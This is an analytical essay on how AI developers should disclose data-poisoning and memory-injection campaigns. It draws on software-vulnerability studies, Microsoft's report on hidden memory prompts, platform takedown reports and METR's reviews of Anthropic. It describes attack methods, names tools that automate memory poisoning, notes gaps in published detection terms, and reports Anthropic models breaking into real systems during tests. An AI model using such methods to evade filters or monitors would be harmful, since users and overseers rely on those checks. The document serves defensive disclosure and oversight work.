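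Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this argument works for software because software is easy to repair. A fix often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are much harder to change. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no update can stop people from relying on a voice to recognise their boss. Publishing a way to detect AI content may not help for long, because attackers can train their systems to evade it. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

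They were writing about AI as a weapon, but in a poisoning campaign AI is the target, so their argument fits some scenarios better than others. Scenario A, in which businesses plant memories through links, resembles ordinary software because the developer can fix its assistant for every user at once. Scenario C, in which a released model contains poison, can be closer to their example of master keys. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Similarly, if a poisoned model is on thousands of other people's computers, the only complete remedy may be to replace every copy.

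Shevlane and Dafoe also expect the largest benefit from a publication to go to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it. A government's hackers probably don't need a report to learn how to plant a web page, but a small marketing agency might, particularly if the report points to a tool that automates the process. A developer shouldn't dismiss the risk just because the most capable attackers already know the method. Nor should it publish just because it expects someone else to release the same details soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think it should instead ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

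### What attackers did after software flaws became public

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured how attackers respond to the publication of software flaws in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* They used records from 14 honeypots, which are computers set up only to attract attacks. The records covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They matched the attacks to 328 randomly chosen flaws, some still secret, some published without a fix and some published with one.

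Publishing a flaw was associated with an extra 0.74 attacks per computer per day in a simple comparison, but only 0.11 in a regression that controlled for differences between flaws, periods and locations. Three of the eight comparisons behind the 0.74 figure account for almost all of it, and none of the three is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Publishing flaws plausibly increases attacks, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

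The timing of the attacks may be more useful to AI developers. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a fix, and 16 days after if a fix came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues suggest that attackers study the fix to learn about the flaw. An AI developer's repairs could also reveal information, such as which websites it has blocked.

The study has serious limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study. Honeypots record attempts but not damage, and they miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

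Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used data from 11 million real computers running Symantec security software. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws each affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

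That figure is the upper end of the range and is based on the number of different malicious files, not the number of victims. Criminals can repackage one attack as many files, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains the whole increase. They had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. They could also find only flaws that Symantec had already linked to known malware, which probably favoured flaws that became popular with criminals. The 312 days are an argument against secrecy, because victims had no warning for most of a year.

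*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* bears more directly on how much to reveal, because it compares flaws published through full disclosure with flaws published through more limited channels. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target systems. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks was the same, but they came earlier. Limiting disclosure therefore seems to have given defenders more time without reducing the number of attacks. How much the extra time helps depends on how defenders use it.

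These findings about software flaws support withholding a backdoor's trigger phrase, but they give little reason to hide that a poisoning campaign took place. Attacks on a software flaw can multiply after publication because the same method works on every computer without the fix. Similarly, anyone who reads a trigger phrase can use it on every copy of the poisoned model. Knowing how many pages were planted gives criminals nothing comparable to use.

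Withholding a trigger also works only if other attackers are unlikely to discover it on their own. A report by the researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart suggests that two groups rarely find the same undisclosed software flaw, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Shevlane and Dafoe instead assume that attackers will often find such flaws independently. An odd phrase that a stranger hid in training data should be even harder to guess than a software flaw is to find, so publishing it would give other attackers something they would almost certainly never have found.

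### What Microsoft revealed about hidden memory prompts

Microsoft's February 2026 report on scenario A is a rare example of a developer making these choices in public. Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Each prompt was an instruction to remember something, such as that a particular website was "the go-to source" on cryptocurrency. Microsoft published these totals, sample prompts, the name of a tool that creates the links and a list of search terms for finding them. It did not name the companies or reveal which assistants had saved the instructions.

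Defenders could see from the totals that the practice was widespread, while imitators learned little except that dozens of businesses were already doing it. But the totals only count attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked the links or how many memories changed, though it may have been able to count clicks, since its security software lets some customers look up who clicked. The totals also omit any buttons that appeared on web pages but never in an email.

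Not naming the companies was a harder choice. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. A business may not have known what the button on its website did, since anyone can add one with a ready-made plugin, so naming it immediately could have been unfair. But without the names, buyers couldn't tell which suppliers had tried to influence their assistants, and the businesses faced no consequences. Microsoft could have written to all 31 and, a month later, named those that still used the prompts. Its post doesn't mention contacting them.

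Anonymous totals are also easy to misreport. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, misreported the 50 prompts from 31 companies as "over 50 companies". A published list would have made the error obvious.

Microsoft's most questionable choice was to publicize the tools. In March, its post named CiteMET, a free package of code for adding the buttons to a website, and AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links without any programming. It also gave the second tool's web address. Site owners can use the names to check whether a contractor has installed either tool, but a working address mostly helps people who want to use it. Marketers could already have found both tools, because their makers promoted them as a "growth hack", but Search Engine Journal then repeated the names to marketers, some of whom had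 probably never heard of them. By September, the post no longer mentioned the second tool and did not explain the removal, which came too late if Microsoft was trying to avoid promoting it.

Microsoft was right to publish its search terms, though doing so carried more risk than is apparent. It told security teams to look for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted source" and "citation", and provided ready-made searches for its own products. An imitator can avoid those words. Microsoft's post also reveals a gap, because it warns users about "always" and "from now on", which the ready-made searches don't include. But too many organisations needed the terms for Microsoft to reach them all in confidence. The words are also the obvious ones to look for, so keeping them secret would have protected very little. In the long run, the better defence is an assistant that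 refuses to save such instructions however someone words them.

Withholding the results for each assistant did the least good. Microsoft revealed only that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. An imitator can test an assistant in a minute by clicking a link and opening the memory settings. Few ordinary users would think to do this, so the secrecy kept more from them than from imitators. Microsoft had a reason for caution, since most of the assistants belonged to competitors who might have needed time to fix them, but it could have agreed with them on a date to publish the results.

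It is unclear whether the report reduced the practice, encouraged it or made no difference. The September version of the post still had the original figures and no later count. Microsoft reported that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour in its assistant, Copilot, but this was already true when it first published the post. In April, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* described a web page with instructions for AI crawlers to write a positive review of an Excel tutorial. This shows that promotional instructions also existed outside memory links, but not whether they had become more common since February.

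Microsoft could find out by repeating its 60-day search. It would have to look for new wording as well as the published terms, because otherwise marketers who had rephrased their prompts would appear to have stopped.

### How marketers, states and protesters respond to exposure

Exposure should deter marketers more than other attackers, provided that the report names them, because businesses have reputations and customers to protect. It is also more likely to deter marketers who think they are doing something wrong, and some may not. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that data poisoning is functionally similar to the optimisation that brands use to appear in AI answers: "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign". Stan Ventures, a search marketing company, was more critical, writing of Microsoft's findings that competition was pushing marketers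 into "ethically gray territory". If a report names a tool but no companies, it promotes the tool to marketers who see nothing wrong with the practice more than it deters them from using it.

States have less to fear from bad publicity. The Pravda network's presence in Common Crawl grew enormously after France exposed it. A developer can still name the websites in such a case, because users benefit from recognising them and the operators already know their own addresses. It should be more careful about revealing which stories worked best, since the operators could use that to ask for more money.

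Some protesters want publicity. The makers of Poison Fountain, which supplies crawlers with faulty code and text, launched it in January 2026 with an appeal to website owners. "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems," they wrote on their website, as quoted by Landymore. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covered the wider movement in August. A developer can't deter these protesters by revealing that they exist, or deny them attention by staying silent.

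Poison Fountain's makers lack proof that it works. A developer that reported a model had become worse at programming because of their data would give them that proof, which they could show to potential recruits. If careful tests found no effect, the developer could publish that, which might persuade some website owners not to take part. But if a developer publishes only reassuring results, people will soon take its silence to mean that the poisoning worked. It should therefore report its results in the same broad terms whether or not it finds an effect.

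An unnamed insider claimed that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If that is true, even a confidential warning could reach the attackers, so developers should limit such warnings to the staff who need them.

The Reddit forum r/poison also started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its best-known success was the false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. One of the posts behind it claimed that he caught the disease from Vice President JD Vance, "aged 205", whose bite would give him superpowers. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary left out the jokes and for a while gave Trump's date of death as 7 June 2026. Reddit took no action against the forum because it considered the posts satire.

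The forum's members could see that they had succeeded by typing a question into DuckDuckGo, so the company wouldn't have told them anything new by confirming it. Users needed a quick correction and an explanation of why the summary had treated a joke as news. The company could provide both without crediting the forum or ranking its posts by how well they worked.

### Announcing a finding without the method

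On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The statement didn't identify the affected algorithms, and the companies are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

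The companies did tell people what to do. They supported the government's call to move faster to "post-quantum" cryptography, newer standards that don't share the weaknesses, and promised to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Attackers learned that the weaknesses existed, but not where to find them.

This secrecy had drawbacks, because people who hear of a danger but can't judge its size may easily overreact. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The US government had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies confirmed three days later that their models were behind the warning.

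Outsiders also can't check a secret method. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic's two announcements fit Swire's model quite well, because publishing the July methods gave attackers little they could use, whereas publishing the December methods might have given them a lot.

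A developer that found a poisoned model could copy part of the December approach by announcing the danger and the remedy but not the trigger. Its announcement would have to be more specific, though, because customers need to know which of the model's work to recheck, whereas companies can switch to new cryptography without knowing what is wrong with the old kind. Announcing only that "some AI models" contained a backdoor would alarm many people while helping very few. The developer should also let someone outside the company test the backdoor in confidence, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's word.

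### Which details to publish, share or withhold

In this table, "at once" means in the developer's first public statement, after any embargo has ended.

| Detail | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That a campaign took place, and which of the developer's products it affected | Publish at once | Users can't protect themselves otherwise, and the attacker will often notice the repairs anyway |
| What users should check, delete or redo | Publish at once | It helps every user and tells attackers almost nothing |
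| The topics and dates of any false answers | Publish at once | Users can recheck what they relied on without learning which planted page caused it |
| The approximate number of attempts | Publish at once | It shows the scale, and rounding stops attackers from working out how many the developer missed |
| Search terms that many outside organisations need | Publish at once | The developer can't reach all of them privately, even though some attackers will change their wording |
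| The approximate number of documents that reached training | Publish later, once the developer has filtered or withdrawn the model | An early figure could encourage the attacker to use a backdoor while it still works |
| Which other companies' products are vulnerable | Publish later, on an agreed date | The companies need time to fix them, but users should eventually know |
| The names of businesses responsible | Publish later, after asking them to explain | Naming them may deter others, but some may not have known |
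| Text patterns and websites that would expose the rest of a hidden campaign | Share in confidence with other developers | They can search their own data before the attacker changes the patterns |
| The trigger for a backdoor | Share in confidence with other developers and an outside tester | Anyone who knows it could use it on every copy of the poisoned model |
| Samples of the planted documents | Share in confidence with independent researchers | They can check the developer's claims without giving imitators a template |
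| The address of a tool that automates the attack | Share in confidence with the site that hosts it | The host may remove it, while publishing the address would bring it new users |
| Which planted pages or wording worked best | Withhold | It would show attackers where to spend their money |
| The exact settings of training-data filters | Withhold | Attackers get few chances to discover them by trial and error |
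| How the developer monitors attackers | Withhold | The attackers would move somewhere else |

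## Publishing regular counts and case reports

A developer could report at fixed intervals on every campaign it has found, instead of deciding case by case which ones to announce. Readers could then follow changes over time and would notice a missing report. Social media companies have published reports like this on covert influence operations since 2017. Those reports mostly cover fake accounts rather than planted documents, but in both cases only the company can see most of the evidence.

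### How platforms began reporting

Around the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. In September 2017, Facebook disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and pages had spent roughly $100,000 on ads. According to Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), the company's public threat reporting began with its findings on the agency. By 2021, Facebook had removed over 150 covert operations, both foreign and domestic.

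Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes case reports. Each describes one network and gives the number of accounts removed, the size of its following, its ad spending and what Meta knows about the people behind it. Meta switched from quarterly to twice-yearly reports, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and published its latest threat report in August 2026.

Google publishes a quarterly list with a sentence or two about each takedown. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists the closure of 110 YouTube channels linked to Chile that had posted in Spanish for one candidate in Colombia's presidential election and against another. The entry doesn't name the channels or give their audience size. Some entries don't give a country of origin, such as one in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) about 40 channels that supported the Bangladeshi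 government.

Twitter went furthest by releasing the posts themselves. Between October 2018 and early 2022, it published 37 datasets from campaigns in 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts, according to the company, now called X. It then stopped public releases and gave new datasets only to approved researchers. That arrangement broke down within months of Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*.

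The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish figures twice a year on the content they removed, the complaints they received and the error rates of their automated systems. It also requires them to publish the results of outside audits and assessments of the risks they create, including risks to elections. Companies still publish these reports in 2026, but the reports give totals for whole categories of content, and the Act doesn't require an account of each influence campaign.

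### One takedown in detail

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network run from Israel that targeted eight countries, including France, Iran, Togo and the United States. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Facebook pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 32,500 accounts followed at least one of the pages, and about 248,000 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators spent about $100 on ads.

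The main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts then used AI to write relevant comments under their posts, to make the posts look popular and reach more people. The operators called this "Mother-Child". Before France's municipal elections in 2026, the network criticised candidates and spread stories about the "Islamization" of the country. Elsewhere it attacked the governments of Iran and Angola. Meta found links to individuals in Israel and concluded that this was a commercial operation, probably working for several clients.

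Outsiders can check some of this. On GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, Meta posts indicators from the operations in its report, and researchers can search for them elsewhere. The Israeli network also used TikTok, X and its own websites, so researchers could look there. But Meta didn't name the individuals or clients, or explain what connected the accounts to them. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the 248,000 followers were people, which matters because the network ran fake accounts to make its other accounts look popular.

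### What outsiders found in the data

Twitter's datasets allowed a much closer check. On 26 October 2022, the company gave researchers the posts from six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Renée DiResta's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory and DFRLab found that 592,333 of the 705,864 posts, or 84%, had received no likes. Twitter's announcement of six foreign networks was accurate, but without this figure readers could easily have assumed that the networks had a large audience.

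Twitter and the researchers had different evidence. Twitter could see login patterns and IP addresses, and used them to link three of the networks to China and three to Iran. As DiResta explains, such signals don't always establish who ran a network or whether a government directed it. Researchers could look at other platforms and traced a few of the Iranian accounts to Reddit.

Released data also let researchers study the campaigns' effects. A team led by the political scientist Gregory Eady compared the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts with the feeds of Americans who had answered surveys in 2016. In 2023, the team reported that 1% of these users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's posts. It found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. ASPI, an Australian think tank, made the archive easier to use by processing it into comparable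 statistics on each campaign's likes, hashtags and links.

But the archive contained only what Twitter had detected and chosen to release. The security researcher Matt Suiche, in *Twitter's Information Operations*, complained that the company's definition excluded domestic campaigns and that it had removed location data from every dataset except the Iranian one. *Five challenges in detection and mitigation of disinformation on social media*, an editorial in a research journal, notes that platforms remove flagged content quickly and in private, so researchers cannot know what is missing from their samples.

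In 2026, X announced its first public takedown in years, a group of roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. X didn't report how much attention those 200 got or what the rest were doing. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, had to reconstruct part of the activity and found that the network had essentially no audience. OpenAI's June report on what looks like part of the same network had been far more detailed.

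### Whether reporting stopped anyone

The evidence on deterrence comes mainly from Meta, and it isn't encouraging. Meta concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". In 2022, it publicly attributed the Doppelganger campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company. Four years later, the company was still running Doppelganger, along with several smaller campaigns aimed at other countries. Doppelganger's activity on Meta's platforms stopped for over a month in early 2026, then resumed with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, shortly before its election.

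Meta argues that constant pressure lowers the quality of these campaigns and reduces their reach. It reports that its systems usually block Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them. Meta's argument is plausible, but the blocking alone may explain the effect. Meta removes accounts and publishes reports at about the same time, so its record can't show what the publicity added. An AI developer that blocked a network's pages and announced it on the same day would have the same difficulty separating the two effects.

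Reporting has a better record of helping people uncover more of an operation. In May 2019, Facebook announced that it had removed a Russian network of 16 Facebook accounts. DFRLab started from these accounts and uncovered a much larger operation, which it named Secondary Infektion. A year later, the research company Graphika had traced more than 2,500 pieces of content to it, on over 300 websites and platforms, going back to 2014. Facebook could not have found most of this alone, because it was on other companies' sites.

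Outsiders can also pass discoveries to the platforms. Meta's August report credits GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, with first drawing attention to a fictitious research institute that a Russian operation used for polls in Moldova. Outsiders can also check whether other companies act on a warning. Stanford's researchers found that dozens of the accounts Meta had identified were still active on X, including 81 linked to China.

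For poisoning, the equivalent of those 16 accounts would be a list of websites or a sample of planted documents. Researchers could then search Common Crawl for similar text, which they couldn't do with only a count.

### Perception hacking and public trust

Reports can also help a campaign that failed. Facebook uses the term "perception hacking" for attempts to exploit people's fear of foreign influence by convincing them that it is everywhere (Columbia Journalism Review). The day before the 2018 US midterm elections, a website claiming to belong to the Internet Research Agency boasted of thousands of fake accounts that could sway the result, but Facebook had found just over a hundred. Before the 2022 midterms, Meta again warned of efforts to create unjustified fears about the vote's security (Peterson, 2022, *Meta cracks down on cyberespionage, warns of 'perception hacking'*).

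An official announcement can give a perception hack the audience it needs. DiResta writes that after X's takedown, politicians described 200 accounts, part of a larger network, as 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres. The inflated figure made it easier to dismiss the many Americans who have ordinary reasons to worry about electricity prices. X had published both numbers, so publishing the right number isn't always enough if a larger one appears beside it.

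The same could happen if a developer announced that a foreign network had planted 40,000 pages. Someone who wanted to discredit AI assistants, or to discredit the people whose opinions the pages echoed, would quote that number. The developer should therefore state what it knows about the pages' effect in the same sentence as the count, or say there that it has not yet measured the effect.

There is less evidence on how these reports affect public trust. Alyukov and colleagues note that alarm about disinformation can lower trust in reliable news, but a report showing that a campaign had no audience may have a different effect. Politics may affect trust more than a report's wording does. After Musk shared the Stanford analysis of the midterm networks, thousands of strangers thanked DiResta for keeping Twitter safe. Within months, congressional investigators were calling the same kind of cooperation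 censorship.

### Criticisms of platform reports

One complaint is that the companies choose which cases to report. Facebook's definition of "coordinated inauthentic behavior" requires fake accounts, so it leaves out many deceptive efforts, such as using political topics to draw people to websites full of ads. Meta replies that it judges behaviour, not opinions, which lets it apply one rule to everyone. Its August report partly supports this, since it covers operations from France, Spain, Israel and Ukraine as well as from Russia and Iran. An AI developer would also have to choose which cases to report. If it counted only covert political campaigns, its reports would omit the businesses in scenario A that plant memories through links, so it should at least publish its definition and the number of cases it left out.

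Critics also object to figures without totals. Meta's August report breaks down the requests to its AI assistant that its software flagged as possible hacking. Nearly 92% involved developing exploits, and about 15% involved software for controlling someone else's computer. But Meta doesn't reveal how many requests it flagged, so there might have been a thousand or ten million. Large developers rarely make statements about poisoning, but Meta says in the report that it filters content from known influence operations and espionage-linked sources out of its training data. It doesn't say how many documents, websites or campaigns this involved, though rounded figures would reveal little to attackers.

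The loss of data access is harder to defend. Full datasets can expose innocent people who replied to a fake account, which is a good reason to restrict them. The Observatory on Social Media's *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), for example, are available only on request, and not to institutions affiliated with foreign militaries. X had also moved to restricted access, but now publishes an announcement that nobody can check. DiResta has a personal stake because she helped run the Stanford centre, but her questions about the other 199,800 accounts are fair. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to some platform data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers access to public data.

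### An outsider who can see the withheld material

A company can withhold evidence from the public and still let someone check it. Anthropic has tried this with its risk reports, which assess how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. It published a redacted version of the August 2026 report and gave the internal version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low".

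*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) set out METR's conclusions that October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

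So the reviewers and the public could accept the same one-word rating and still expect different things. They have reason to expect the risk to stay low as models improve only if they think it is low because of the safeguards rather than the models' limits.

An outside reviewer could find weaknesses in a developer's defenses against poisoning. Suppose a developer reports removing 400 planted documents before training. The public would see only a success, but a reviewer who reads the documents might notice that all 400 shared one odd phrase and conclude that the filter would have missed a more careful attacker.

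Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August, while assembling material for METR, that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

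This kind of review has weaknesses. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't check what the company had left out of it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the social ties.

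Giving evaluators deeper access can make their published results harder to check. Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that evaluators can examine information that would help malicious actors or competitors if published. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment.

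METR partly addresses this with a short statement at the top of each report about what the company could redact and whether this affected the findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. A poisoning report could carry a similar statement, which would take the developer very little effort and let readers know whether the omitted material was important.

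### Numbers for a report on poisoning

A regular report on poisoning could include five measures, but each would mislead if a developer published it alone.

| Measure | How it could mislead alone | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents detected and removed | It rises when the filters improve, so better protection looks like a worse threat | The share of data examined, and how many documents had already reached training |
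| Share of crawled data examined | A high share looks thorough even if the search can't recognise most poison | The share of test documents that the search found |
| Campaigns by type | One operator's work can count as one campaign or ten, and a tiny campaign counts as much as a huge one | The rule for separating campaigns, and the rough size of each |
| Answers affected | A tiny percentage can be a great many answers, and zero may mean that nobody tested | The number of answers tested, with topics and languages |
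| Users notified | It counts messages and not harm or repairs | The estimated number of users affected, and how many acted |

The number of documents is the easiest to misread. In this illustration, two developers crawl equally large parts of the web and look for planted documents in a random sample of what they collected:

| | Share examined | Documents found | Estimate for the whole crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
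| Developer A | 5% | 2,000 | 2,000 ÷ 0.05 = 40,000 |
| Developer B | 50% | 8,000 | 8,000 ÷ 0.5 = 16,000 |

If A and B published only the number of planted documents they found, B would appear to have four times as many as A. B probably has less than half as many, because it examined ten times as large a share of its data. Leaving out the share examined would make B look worse for searching more thoroughly.

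The estimates depend on the samples being random. Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts were the ones where staff expected trouble, not a random sample, and the fourth incident was outside that set. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A developer that checks only the websites it already suspects could examine millions of documents and still miss a campaign on sites it trusts.

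Even a random sample doesn't help if the search can't recognise poison. A developer can test its search by adding harmless fake poison to a copy of its data. If the search finds 600 of 1,000 test documents, it probably misses about 40% of documents like them. At that rate, developer B's estimate would rise from 16,000 to about 27,000 (16,000 ÷ 0.6). The true figure could be even higher, because real attackers may hide their work better than the testers. The developer should publish one rounded detection rate and give the results for each type of poison only to an outside reviewer, because attackers would choose whichever type the search misses most.

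A count of campaigns depends on how the counter separates one from the next. Meta now describes Doppelganger as a portfolio of separate campaigns, so a tally could include several where it used to include one, even if the same people were doing the same amount of work. Counting accounts or channels avoids this problem but doesn't measure whether anyone watched them. For example, the trade site PPC Land counted 18,532 YouTube channels in Google's bulletin for the third quarter of 2025, without regard to their audience.

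A developer can estimate how many answers were affected by rerunning a random sample without the planted pages. Suppose an assistant gives 1 billion answers a month, and the developer finds that 3 of 10,000 sampled answers changed in substance because of those pages. That is 0.03%, or about 300,000 answers a month, though with only 3 cases the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60,000 to 880,000. The affected answers may also cluster in one language or on one topic, as citations of hostile-state sources did among Russian-language answers in Latvia, so the overall rate could be low even if the problem is serious in that language or on that topic.

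This method doesn't work for poison in training data. A developer that hasn't trained comparison models should write "not measured" in that row, because readers would take a zero or a blank to mean that the poison had no effect.

The number of users notified can rise just because a developer sends everyone a vague warning. In scenario A, 100,000 notices might lead 8,000 people to delete a planted memory. The number of people who delete the memory is a better measure of whether the notice worked, and the developer can count them from its own records.

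Any of these numbers can also change because the developer changed how it counts. In late 2025, Meta's estimates of how often people saw nudity, violent content and bullying on Facebook went up. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to better training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled samples. A developer that improves its poison filter will see a similar increase. It can run the old and new filters on the same data for one period and publish both results, so readers can see how much of the increase came from the filter.

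## Writing a common reporting standard

If each developer defines a campaign differently, nobody can add up their counts or check whether two companies found the same poison. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies currently decide how, when and what to report about AI incidents. Several organisations have already written general forms for reporting AI failures, and a poisoning standard could build on one of them.

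### Four existing formats

FLARE-AI is an open-source form that Longpre and colleagues built after comparing 12 others. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material (in which case the form stops and directs the user to the authorities). The answers determine which questions follow. At the end, the user can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

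FLARE-AI suits a poisoned model better than a failed attack, because it defines a flaw as a set of conditions that lets someone violate a policy. If someone planted pages and the developer's filters removed them all, there may be no flaw to describe. Longpre and colleagues also don't cover problems that spread through shared training data, which they leave for future work. This matters in scenario C, where the reporter may not know which other models were trained on the same data.

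MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In 2024 it added a scheme for sharing incidents, and *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Anyone can submit a report. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports, according to SecurityWeek. The scheme is the best of the four for describing an attacker because it uses STIX, a standard data format for threat information that can link one campaign to its indicators and to several targets. It has no process for making its reports public, although ATLAS publishes separate case studies and had moved to monthly updates by May 2026, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

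The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote its framework so that governments could compare incidents across borders. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 possible criteria to 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Reporters can also state whether the incident involved training data, but the framework has no field for who attacked the system or how other developers could recognise the same attack.

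The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms and near harms, mostly from news stories. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. This works for scenario B, where assistants cite a state-linked network and journalists can see the citations, but not for poison that only the developer knows about.

| Format | Who files | Who reads | Fields (required / total) | Failed attempt | Campaign against several models |
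|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Recipients the reporter chooses | 6 / 17 to 30 | Awkward without a flaw to describe | One report can name several systems and go to all their developers |
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone | Trusted members | 15 / 53 | Unclear, because the scheme covers incidents in working systems | Fits well |
| OECD framework | Anyone, including developers and users | Mainly governments | 7 / 29 | Fits as a "hazard" if it could plausibly have led to harm | Can list several systems, but not how the campaign reached each one |
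| AI Incident Database | Anyone | The public | 7 / 19 | Fits only as a near harm, usually after press coverage | Fits after press coverage |

None of these formats is built around the difference between an attempt, ingestion and an effect. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, uses software that classified Microsoft's report on hidden memory prompts as an "incident", which in the OECD's terms means that harm occurred. The AI-generated explanation was that Microsoft had tracked "actual attempts", but Microsoft hadn't reported that any memory changed. A form with a separate box for each stage would have made this mistake less likely.

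### What triggers a report, and how serious it is

A standard that covers all attempts, including failed ones, gives the earliest warning. Other industries learn a lot from events that harmed nobody. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. But they warn that a low reporting threshold can overwhelm a system with useless reports.

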